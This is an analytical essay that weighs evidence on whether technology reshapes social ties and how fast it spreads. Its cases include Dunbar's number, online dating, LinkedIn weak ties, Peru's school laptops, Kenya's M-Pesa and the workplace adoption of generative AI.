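In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with newer data and two statistical methods that allow for how closely species are related. The first method gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, with 95 percent confidence intervals running from 4 to 520 people. The second gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. These ranges are too wide to support any particular number. The estimates are also averages, so even a precise one would not be an upper limit.

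This criticism defeats the argument from primate brains, but it does not affect direct counts of people's contacts. Dunbar's later review, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, lists such counts from Christmas card lists, wedding guests, phone calls, emails and other sources. Their averages range from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. The sources differ in whom they include, since a wedding list depends on the couple's budget and an email network may include colleagues the sender barely knows. The overall mean may therefore be close to 150 partly because of which sources are on the list.

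The claim that technology has not enlarged people's networks requires only that the number of real relationships stay about the same as contact gets easier, whether or not that number is 150. The surveys support this for close friends but leave it uncertain for everyone else.

### New friends, same pattern of calls

Time could limit close friendships even if the brain did not. In *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012) studied how 24 students divided their phone calls over 18 months. The students left school in the fourth month, and 18 of them went on to university, which changed many of their friendships.

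The researchers split the 18 months into three equal periods. For each period they ranked a student's contacts by number of calls and worked out the share of calls that went to each rank. They called these shares the student's social signature. On average, women made 25 percent of their calls to one person and 48 percent to their top three. For men the figures were 20 and 40 percent.

The researchers measured how much the students' contacts changed with the Jaccard index, the number of contacts on both of two lists divided by the number on at least one. Between the first and second periods, the index averaged 0.36 for the students' top 20 contacts, which means about 11 of the 20 names appeared on both lists. For all contacts, the index was only 0.22.

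To measure how much the pattern changed, they compared signatures with a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are two signatures, and H is their entropy, which is higher when someone spreads calls more evenly. D is zero when the signatures are identical. A student's own signatures in consecutive periods differed by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.086 between different students. A student who relied heavily on two people at school tended to rely heavily on two people at university, even if the two people had changed.

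Saramäki and colleagues attribute this to limits on time and on the emotional effort that close relationships need. Their explanation fits the findings, but they studied only a small group of young people. Because the students used mobile phones throughout, the study cannot show whether their habits would persist with a new technology, only that the habits persisted through a change of friends.

### Friendships across income lines

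Social media could change whom people know even if it doesn't change how many close friends they have. A user can send a friend request to a rich stranger as easily as to a poor neighbour. *Social capital I* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) used 21 billion Facebook friendships to study the ties between Americans of different economic status, including how those ties relate to poor children's chances of earning more as adults.

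Their main measure is economic connectedness. *Economic connectivity and clustering*, a study that applies it to the health of mothers and infants, explains that the researchers had data on 72.2 million users aged 25 to 44. For the people in an area who are below the national midpoint in economic status, they took the average share of friends who are above it and divided that share by 50 percent:

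economic connectedness = share of friends above the midpoint / 0.5

The score is 0 if poorer people have no richer friends and 1 if half of their friends are richer, as one would expect if status had no influence on friendship. If 30 percent are richer, the score is 0.6.

Richer people make up a smaller share of poorer Americans' friends than of richer Americans' friends. The companion paper, *Social capital II* (2022), attributes about half of this gap to exposure, because rich and poor people tend to belong to different schools, churches and other groups. It attributes the other half to "friending bias", which means that even within the same group, poorer people are less likely to befriend richer members.

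Facebook has therefore not removed old divisions between rich and poor, though anyone can use it to contact almost anyone. This weakly supports the direction claim, that technology strengthens existing trends and inequalities. Many Facebook friends met offline, so the data largely record friendships that the site did not create. The data also come from a single period and cannot show whether the gap would be wider or narrower without Facebook.

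### Couples who met online

Dating is the clearest case in which the internet changed whom people meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the internet had helped friends and relatives introduce couples more efficiently, as Fischer's finding about the telephone would suggest. They used surveys from 2009 and 2017 that asked American adults to describe in their own words how they had met their partner, and sorted about 5,400 answers from people in heterosexual couples.

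| How the couple met | Couples who met in 1995 | Couples who met in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| Through or as co-workers | 19% | 11% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| At primary or secondary school | 10% | 5% |
| Through or as neighbours | 8% | 3% |

Some couples are counted in more than one row. The rise in couples meeting at bars and restaurants, for example, comes entirely from those who found each other online and then met for a drink. About 65 percent of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online.

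Friends rarely continued their role as matchmakers online. In the 2017 survey, almost 90 percent of couples who met online had previously been strangers, and a third person had introduced fewer than 4 percent, down from 11 percent in the 2009 survey.

Part of this change was already under way, as couples had been meeting less often through family, church, school and neighbours since 1940. But friends were the most common way to meet from the end of the Second World War until about 2013, when the internet overtook them. Dating is therefore a counterexample to the direction claim, at least as far as friends are concerned. The structure of ties changed too. A couple who meet as strangers connect two circles of people that may have been unconnected, while a couple who meet through a friend already belong to overlapping circles. Companies such as Match Group, which owns Tinder, also took over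 from friends as go-betweens.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several reasons. A dating site offers far more possible partners than any friend can, and more current information about who is single. It also lets people keep their dating life private from their mothers. How a couple met made no difference to the quality of the relationship or how long it lasted, so friends' vetting of partners apparently brought no lasting advantage.

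The change took about two decades, partly because of technical and social delays. Online dating grew after the first popular web browsers appeared in the mid-1990s, then levelled off at about 22 percent of new couples between 2005 and 2009. It grew again once smartphones became common, and dating apps account for at least half of the growth from 2010 to 2017. Online dating also became less embarrassing as people came to know others who had tried it, the kind of process Granovetter's threshold model describes.

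The surveys' one serious weakness is that only 11 to 13 percent of the people originally approached took part. Faulty memory is less of a problem, because people tend to forget the role of friends in the distant past, which would make the decline in introductions by friends look smaller than it was.

### Weak ties and jobs

In 1973 Granovetter argued that people find jobs more easily through acquaintances, whom he called weak ties, than through close friends. Close friends tend to know the same things, while acquaintances hear about openings elsewhere. But MIT News reported that some scholars had recently come to suspect the opposite.

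Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and four colleagues published a test in 2022. LinkedIn suggests "people you may know" to its members. In experiments between 2015 and 2019, it randomly gave more than 20 million members different versions of the program that makes these suggestions. Some versions led people to form more weak ties, and others led them to form fewer. The researchers used the version each member received as an instrument, as Dittmar used distance from Mainz, except that LinkedIn had actually assigned the versions at random. Random assignment matters here because people who are looking for work also make new contacts.

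They measured the strength of a tie partly by the number of connections two people shared:

strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

M is the number of connections two people share, and D₁ and D₂ are the total numbers of connections each has. If each has 100 connections and they share 20, the strength is 20/178, or about 0.11. The researchers counted a job as passing along a tie when one person joined a company where the other had worked for at least a year and the two had been connected for at least a year.

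Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ties did, and more than ties between people with almost no shared connections. When the researchers measured strength by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties mattered more in industries that relied heavily on digital technology, and strong ties mattered more in the others.

A change to LinkedIn's software altered the networks of millions of people and affected where some of them worked. This goes beyond what Fischer found for the telephone, since the new ties had practical effects. But shared connections were one of the main factors in the program's suggestions, so LinkedIn mostly extended people's networks to friends of friends, whereas dating sites connected people with no friends in common.

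### Microsoft in 2020

Workers could make video calls for years before many of them worked from home. Yang, Holtz and colleagues report in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* that no more than 5 percent of Americans worked from home more than three days a week before the COVID-19 pandemic. By April 2020, as many as 37 percent were doing so full-time. The technology had barely changed in those few weeks. Once it became dangerous to wait, people adopted what others had already developed, as in Japan after 1853.

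This supports the claim that society sets the pace of change, because technical capacity had clearly not been the main obstacle. It also shows how fast society can move. Factory owners took decades to rebuild around electric motors, while many offices sent their staff home within weeks. The offices did not have to scrap a building first, and most of their staff already had computers.

Yang and colleagues studied how the shift to remote work during the pandemic affected working relationships at Microsoft, using records of emails, calendars, messages and calls from 61,182 employees in the United States. The pandemic also closed schools and caused stress, which could have changed how people worked wherever they were. To separate these effects from those of remote work, they used employees who had already worked from home before the pandemic as a comparison, because these employees lived through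 the same events without changing where they worked.

Company-wide remote work made the network of working relationships more static and more divided into separate groups, with fewer ties between distant parts of the company. Employees spent less time in meetings and other live conversations and relied more on messages that colleagues could answer later. The researchers warn that these changes may make it harder for information to travel through the company.

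At Microsoft, an employee could call anyone in the company as easily as a teammate, but contact between groups still fell. One plausible reason is that people in an office meet colleagues from other departments by chance, while someone has to decide to make a call. The internet helped strangers meet for dating because they wanted to meet new people, whereas most people at Microsoft were trying to finish work with their existing colleagues.

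The results come from one technology company in the first months of an emergency. Employees may later have built new habits for meeting other groups. The study also measures the loss of the office and the greater use of calls and messages together, so it does not show that video calls themselves divided the company.

### AI companions

Telephones, social media and video calls connect people to each other. An AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, can take the place of the other person, so it is a more direct test of the ceiling claim, that technology cannot replace the human social network.

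Early experiments with AI companions have had mixed results. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They measured how participants felt, so their results don't show whether participants went on to see their friends more or less.

Also in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants decided how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot. To find out whether companions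 replace friends, researchers would need to give them to some people and not to others, and follow both groups' friendships for much longer than a month.

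## School laptops in Peru and mobile money in Kenya

Much of the case for the direction claim comes from projects that took computers and phones to poor countries. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, saw many such projects fail in India and concluded that technology amplifies existing abilities and intentions. He developed this thesis in several papers and in his book *Geek Heresy* (2015). A programme that gave laptops to Peruvian schoolchildren fits the thesis well. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, is harder to reconcile with it.

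### Multiplying ability and intention

Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology's effect is multiplicative rather than additive. If the effect were additive, a laptop would help every school by about the same amount. If it is multiplicative, a laptop helps a lot in a school that already teaches well and very little in one that barely teaches. Technology can also do harm, for example by making a corrupt official more efficient at corruption.

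Suppose a pupil at a strong school learns 80 new words a month and a pupil at a weak school learns 20. Both schools then get the same laptops.

| Effect of the laptops | Strong school | Weak school | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Add 20 words at each school | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Multiply learning by 1.5 at each school | 120 | 30 | 90 | 4.0 |
| Multiply by 1.5 at the strong school and 1.1 at the weak one | 120 | 22 | 98 | 5.5 |

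In the third row, equal access widens the gap by half, although both schools improve by the same proportion. Toyama thinks the fourth row is closer to what happens, and he gives three reasons. Richer people can afford more and better technology, and companies design it for them. They also have more education and better connections. Finally, they are more likely to have the habit of using a device to improve their position, while most people, rich or poor, prefer entertainment after a long day's work. He doesn't blame the poor for this, since a farmer whose harvest has always depended on pests and the weather has good reason to think that extra effort changes little.

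To show that access to technology is not enough, Toyama imagines a university researcher and a very poor farmer who each have 24 hours and a computer with internet access to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, partly because people tend to have friends with similar incomes, so the researcher would have richer friends to ask.

His main real-world example is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments and charities set up in poor villages. Some promoters wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Most telecentres could not cover their running costs, which were typically more than $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

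Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama, objects that most technology projects fail in Silicon Valley too, and that the successes are what count. This is a fair argument for continuing to try, because one very large success could outweigh many failures. But it does not explain why some projects succeed, which is the subject of Toyama's thesis.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

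One Laptop per Child began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where in 2005 its founders announced a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. They advertised a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru bought 902,000 laptops, more than any other country.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large randomised trial of Peru's school laptop programme, in 318 rural primary schools. After 15 months, schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, up from 0.12. Pupils used computers much more at school and at home, but the trial found no effect on test scores in mathematics or language. A 2012 version of the paper also found no effect on enrolment, but found some gains in general cognitive skills.

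Factory managers took decades to learn how to use electric motors, and fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn how to use laptops. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues therefore looked at results over ten years in *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024). The government had since given laptops to the comparison group in the first trial, so they could not go back to those schools. They used 531 other rural schools from the same lottery, 296 that had won laptops and 235 that had not.

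Second-grade test scores from 2009 to 2016 still showed no improvement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics or 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Each year, 86.9 percent of pupils in the comparison schools moved up a grade, and the share in the laptop schools was one percentage point lower. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university.

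A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 suggests why. Teachers in laptop schools were more than twice as likely as those in comparison schools to have been trained on the machines, but they were no better at using them. Teachers in the comparison schools reported using computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and those in laptop schools reported only 0.8 hours more. Pupils became much better at operating the laptops and used them more for entertainment, but they did no better overall on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed.

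This is what Toyama's thesis predicts for schools with little capacity to amplify. Cueto and colleagues also found that the extra entertainment was concentrated among children from poorer households, which hints at a widening gap. In the 2024 version, delays in finishing primary school were worse for children whose caregivers had less education, but this is weak evidence because the effect on completion is not significant in the later version.

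The trials are still a weak test of amplification, because all the schools were rural and the programme targeted poor districts. If the laptops were a poor way to teach reading and mathematics, they would have failed in excellent schools as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same laptops to strong and weak schools and compare the gains. Toyama cites the education researcher Mark Warschauer, who found that computers helped well-run schools and did nothing for struggling ones or even harmed them. But well-run schools differ from struggling ones in many other ways, which could also explain his finding.

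Another Peruvian study makes it harder to blame the schools alone. Cueto and colleagues describe research by Leah Lakdawala and others, which found that second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after primary schools gained an internet connection, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Schools were not connected at random, so those with internet may have been improving for other reasons. If the result is right, Peruvian schools could make use of new technology, given time and something more useful than a laptop without internet access.

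### Sending money by text message

M-Pesa began in March 2007. "M" stands for mobile, and *pesa* is Swahili for money. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the same amount to the customer's phone account. The customer sends it to someone else by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. In its early years a transfer cost 30 shillings, about 40 US cents, plus 1 to 2 percent to withdraw the money.

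By 2011 about 70 percent of Kenyan adults had signed up for M-Pesa. This was very fast, in a country with only about a thousand bank branches, but much of what the service needed was already in place. *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) reports that 69 percent of the households surveyed in 2008 owned a mobile phone. About three-quarters of agents already made most of their living by selling phones or other products of Safaricom, the company behind M-Pesa. This speed is compatible with the pace claim because neither the company nor its customers had to reorganise very much before using the service.

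Many Kenyan families depend on relatives who have moved away for work. Before M-Pesa, most of these relatives carried money home themselves or sent it with friends or bus drivers, and thieves took some of it. The average transfer in the survey came from more than 200 kilometres away, a bus ride that cost about $5.

Jack and Suri use a model of three people who insure each other to show why cheaper transfers matter. Each transfer has a fixed cost, whatever its size. In an invented example, two brothers in Nairobi have 45 shillings each and their mother, after a bad harvest, has 10. If a transfer costs 10 and both sons send enough to make all three equal, each person ends up with about 27, after 20 in transfer costs. If only one son sends money, he and his mother end up with 22.5 each, and his brother keeps 45. Assuming an extra shilling is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much,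 the family is better off if only one son sends money. If a transfer costs 1, the family is better off if both do, and the mother ends up with about 33.

The survey results fit this model. Jack and Suri first interviewed 3,000 households in 2008 and compared 2,282 of them over time. In each round of interviews, at least half had suffered a setback in the previous six months, such as illness or a failed crop. After a setback, households without M-Pesa cut their spending per person by about 7 percent, while users made no significant cut. Users also received money from more people, and from a larger share of the relatives and friends they exchanged money with. When someone fell ill, households without M-Pesa paid for treatment partly by spending less on other things, including education.

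People who choose a new service may already be better at coping with setbacks. The researchers therefore also compared households by how many agents had opened nearby, since the number of agents grew fourfold between the main survey rounds. Households with better access to agents coped better. In data from before 2007, households in areas that later gained many agents had not coped better than others, which makes it more likely that M-Pesa was the cause.

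### The poverty estimate

For *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack (2016) returned to Kenyan households in 2014 and compared those that had gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those that had gained few or none. Among households headed by women, those that had gained six agents spent about 18.5 percent more per person than those that had gained none. Their rate of extreme poverty, meaning less than $1.25 a day per person, was 9.2 percentage points lower. Scaling up to the whole country, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty and had led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation.

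Most of these were one-woman businesses. Suri told MIT News that a woman who used to grow vegetables might now take them to market or open a kiosk. In *Mobile money access lifted two percent of Kenyan households* (2016), she adds that cash in the house "gets used by the whole house", but a phone account lets a woman keep her savings separate.

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere dispute these findings in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019). In *Another False Messiah* (2019), a summary of their criticism in The Elephant, they argue that Suri and Jack overlooked business failures and the harm new businesses do to existing ones. If a new vegetable stall takes half its customers from the stall next door, counting the new trader as a gain overstates the benefit.

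This criticism applies more strongly to the national totals than to the comparison between households. Women whose businesses had failed by 2014 would mostly have reported another occupation, so the survey already leaves out many early failures. If the traders who lost customers lived near the same agents, their losses would also lower the measured benefit. But if they lived in areas that had gained few agents, their losses would make M-Pesa look better than it was.

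Suri and Jack's tables contain another reason for caution. The poverty estimate is based on how much households spent in 2014. When the researchers instead measured the change in each household's spending since 2008, they found no significant gain on average. Households headed by women still gained, but the difference between six new agents and none was 8.5 percent, less than half the estimate based on 2014 spending. Some of M-Pesa's benefits may already have been present in 2008, a year after it began, which would make the change look too small. The researchers had also lost touch with 35 percent of households outside Nairobi by 2014.

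There is therefore fairly strong evidence that M-Pesa protected families from setbacks, but weaker evidence that it reduced poverty. Suri and Jack ended their paper by saying that mobile money causes economic development. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* describes the research as careful but this claim as stronger than the evidence supports, which seems right.

### Did M-Pesa follow existing patterns?

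In one sense, M-Pesa is a good example of amplification. Kenyans already sent money home, and the service made it cheaper and safer. The total amount households reported sending and receiving did not rise between the first two survey rounds, though a drought may have left people with less to send. The first users were richer and better educated than later users. Safaricom, which already dominated the Kenyan phone market, gained a business that brought in 11 percent of its revenue by 2010.

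M-Pesa's protection against setbacks such as a failed crop or an illness mainly helped poorer households. Toyama had predicted the opposite in 2011, writing that without heavy investment in people and institutions, mobile phones would "continue to privilege richer and more powerful individuals". Jack and Suri found strong protection among the poorest three-fifths of households and no significant effect among the richest two-fifths. This is probably because richer households could already get through a bad month without M-Pesa.

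A technology can narrow a gap when it gives poor people something that richer people already had, as long as they can use it without much new skill. A simple multiplier doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that people who have more of something can always use more of it. People needed little training to send a text message, but teachers needed much more to teach with laptops, and most of those in Peru never got enough.

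M-Pesa also changed some of the ties themselves. Jack, Ray and Suri (2014), in *Transaction Networks*, found that users exchanged money with people over a wider area, and that help was more likely to go both ways. If Suri is right about women's savings, some power within the household shifted too. M-Pesa therefore counts against the direction claim as a general rule, since it reduced one inequality and probably weakened another. It is still consistent with the narrower idea that a technology needs some existing ability and intention to work on, because a family with no relative able to send money would have gained little from it.

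### What would count against amplification

Like the ceiling claim, the narrower idea is easy to defend after the fact. A supporter can say that the manager of a successful telecentre must have been unusually able, or that Kenyans must have had strong family ties. Researchers must measure ability and intention before the technology arrives to test the thesis.

They could then give the same technology to strong and weak users and compare the results. If the weak users gained more, even if only in proportion to where they started, the thesis would be wrong about that technology. Experiments that give novices and experts the same AI tool can test the thesis this way. An equivalent test in Kenya would record, before anyone signs up for M-Pesa, which households have relatives who can afford to help. Amplification predicts that those households would gain most, and it would be in doubt if households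 without such relatives were protected just as well.

Toyama's theory would also be weakened if a technology created the intention it was supposed to amplify. He mentions research finding that cable television empowered rural women in India, and other studies suggesting that programmes made for city audiences changed attitudes in the countryside. He treats these as encouraging exceptions to television's disappointing record in education and farming. But if television can change what people want, it can start a trend as well as amplify one.

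## Generative AI at work, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and code on request, in November 2022. Like M-Pesa, it ran on devices people already owned, and it spread very quickly. Employers' gains have come more slowly. Surveys now cover both the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and its results for employers, which allows a first test of the pace claim on AI itself.

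### The case for decades

"AI as Normal Technology," an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument for slow change. They restated the argument that September. By "normal" they mean that, as with electricity and other powerful technologies, a long chain of steps separates the invention of AI from its effects on society. They expect the large economic effects to take decades even if AI keeps improving quickly.

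The chain runs from invention through application to diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as a better way to train a model, and companies build it into a product. People then learn to use the product, and organisations, laws and customs change to make the most of it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that the early stages also need feedback from the later ones. The program AlphaZero surpassed all humans at chess in three hours because it could learn by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because engineers have to test each improvement on real roads.

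Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Building a product is slow where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Users are slow to change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even slower. Air traffic controllers work with mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from failing to modernise is obvious.

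Some of these limits are technical. A sepsis tool that misses most cases is not yet good, much as early hybrid maize was only slightly better than the old varieties. The neglect of thinking models also had a technical remedy, although it had looked like a matter of habit. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

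The argument is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers find its core almost tautological, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like 2025. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, but they think the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain.

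### Why AI might spread faster

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present judgements about its limits will no longer matter. He may be right, but this is a forecast about future systems, while other replies apply to tools that people can already use.

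AI requires little new equipment from its users. Manufacturers needed motors, wiring and cheap power to electrify, while anyone with a phone can try a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and contrast this with the 1990s, when people gradually learned to use the internet while waiting years for cheaper computers and faster connections. AI users don't have that wait, so they must decide at once whether to adopt each new feature. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel dramatically faster but speeds it up only slightly, because people and organisations still need time to learn.

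AI could also help with its own adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. People had to redraw factory plans to suit motors, but an AI system can do some of the adaptation itself, such as drafting training material or rewriting old software to work with new tools.

AI would make the biggest difference if it could do whole jobs. An employer could then replace a worker without changing the rest of the organisation, much as mill owners replaced a steam engine with a motor. The mill owners saved little because fuel was a small cost, but wages are a large share of most firms' costs, so replacing workers could save much more. Firms that moved first might take customers from cautious ones, as Uber did from taxi companies. This would be Dafoe's mechanism of competition, but between firms instead of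 states.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what employees know about how their organisation works is unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it from documents. They also expect businesses to keep people in charge of specifying and checking the work, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of their view, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that, even after a gradual start, AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

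### Counting people, firms and hours

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Workplace surveys give a more modest picture, and their results differ because they measure different things. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, estimates how many workers use generative AI and for how long. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish news article, reports the bank's results. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies about their profits and about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

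| What the survey counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US workers who used generative AI at work (St. Louis Fed) | 31%, late 2024 | 41%, November 2025 |
| US working hours in which people used it (St. Louis Fed) | – | just under 6%, November 2025 |
| US firms that used AI (Census Bureau) | about 18%, November 2025 | about 22%, July 2026 |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up agents (McKinsey) | 27%, 2025 | 40%, 2026 |
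| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey) | about the same | 37%, 2026 |

The Census Bureau's figure is low partly because it counts a corner shop as much as a hospital. A hypothetical town has nine shops with ten employees each and a hospital with 410. If half of the hospital's staff use a chatbot for an hour a day and nobody else in town uses one, 10 percent of employers and 41 percent of workers use AI, but only for about 5 percent of all working hours in the town. The real St. Louis figures imply that workers who used AI used it for about a seventh of their working time, or a little over an hour in an eight-hour day.

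Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then began asking about AI use in any business function, so comparing answers from before and after the change will overestimate the growth in AI use.

Counts of weekly users include people who make a single request, such as for a recipe. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, found in 2025 that more than 70 percent of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Professional use can also be more limited than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

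Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends on whether adoption is measured by the number of users or by hours of use. In *Innovation At The Speed Of AI*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Waller (2025) said that personal computers took 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones six, and that AI was spreading even faster. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. By August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers had reached 20 percent in three years. But computers were expensive, and AI use in 2024 took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, so AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

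That argument has since weakened, because the later estimate of nearly 6 percent of hours is above the entire earlier range, if the two are comparable. Their point about ChatGPT's growth has weakened too. They argued that its first 100 million users were mostly curious early adopters, and that the total had only doubled a year later. But weekly users then rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025.

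McKinsey's results show the clearest gap between use and benefit. Large firms expanded their use of agents by half in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit did not grow. In McKinsey's survey of the previous year, the firms that gained most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned their workflows. This fits the history of electric motors, though well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and benefiting from AI. McKinsey also earns money by advising companies on such redesigns.

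### Ten months to double output

Programming is the best place to look for large gains, since over 70 percent of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. In experiments on isolated coding tasks, AI made people 21 to 56 percent faster, but in a field trial it made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites these results and adds a study of a whole company over 28 months.

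In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for checking and that are then added to the company's software. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so they reached the target in the tenth month.

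He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed. To separate the first effect of adoption from later gains, they fitted this equation:

log(y) = α + β₁A + β₂ log(1 + C) + θM

Here y is a developer's pull requests in a month and α is the developer's usual level. A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, C is the number of lines of code the developer has produced with AI up to the previous month, and M is 1 after the officer announced the target. At the usage level of April 2026, the last three terms contributed 0.14, 0.45 and −0.05. They sum to 0.54, and e^0.54 is 1.72, so AI use was associated with a 72 percent rise in output. The rise was 46 percent after the researchers controlled for anything that affected all developers in the same month, and they treat this as their main estimate.

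Most of the gain therefore came gradually. In the stricter version, adoption raised output by about 12 percent at first, and the announcement had little effect. The estimate for β₂ was 0.041, so each doubling of accumulated use went with about 3 percent more pull requests.

This looks like the kind of slow learning that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but the researchers could not separate it from improvements in the technology. AI developers released much better coding models in September and November 2025 and in February 2026, while the company's engineers were gaining experience. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may partly explain heavy use. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average effects of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero.

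Developers did not appear to cheat by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in collections of code that the company had started since 2022. In older collections, output rose by 12 percent, which could be due to chance. New factories had likewise gained most from electric motors. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

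As developers wrote more code, reviewing it became the bottleneck. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI systems reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but this measure misses many kinds of fault.

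People's attention limited the company's output, as the pace claim predicts. But the company rebuilt its checking process within months, largely by giving the work to AI, which supports the reply that AI can help with its own adoption. It is too early to say whether this change will leave the company with software that nobody on its staff fully understands.

He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case. The gain was also expensive, with monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rising from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

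### From code to the wider economy

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A large speedup in coding can lead to a much smaller increase in software releases. Suppose writing code is 36 percent of the work of producing a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 percent of the original time, so developers can produce 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, they could produce only 56 percent more, because the other tasks would still take as long as before.

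The lack of extra downloads suggests a limit outside the firm as well. People may not want more software or may not have time to try it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related problem in law and science, where competition can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the lawyers produce more, but the court still reaches one verdict.

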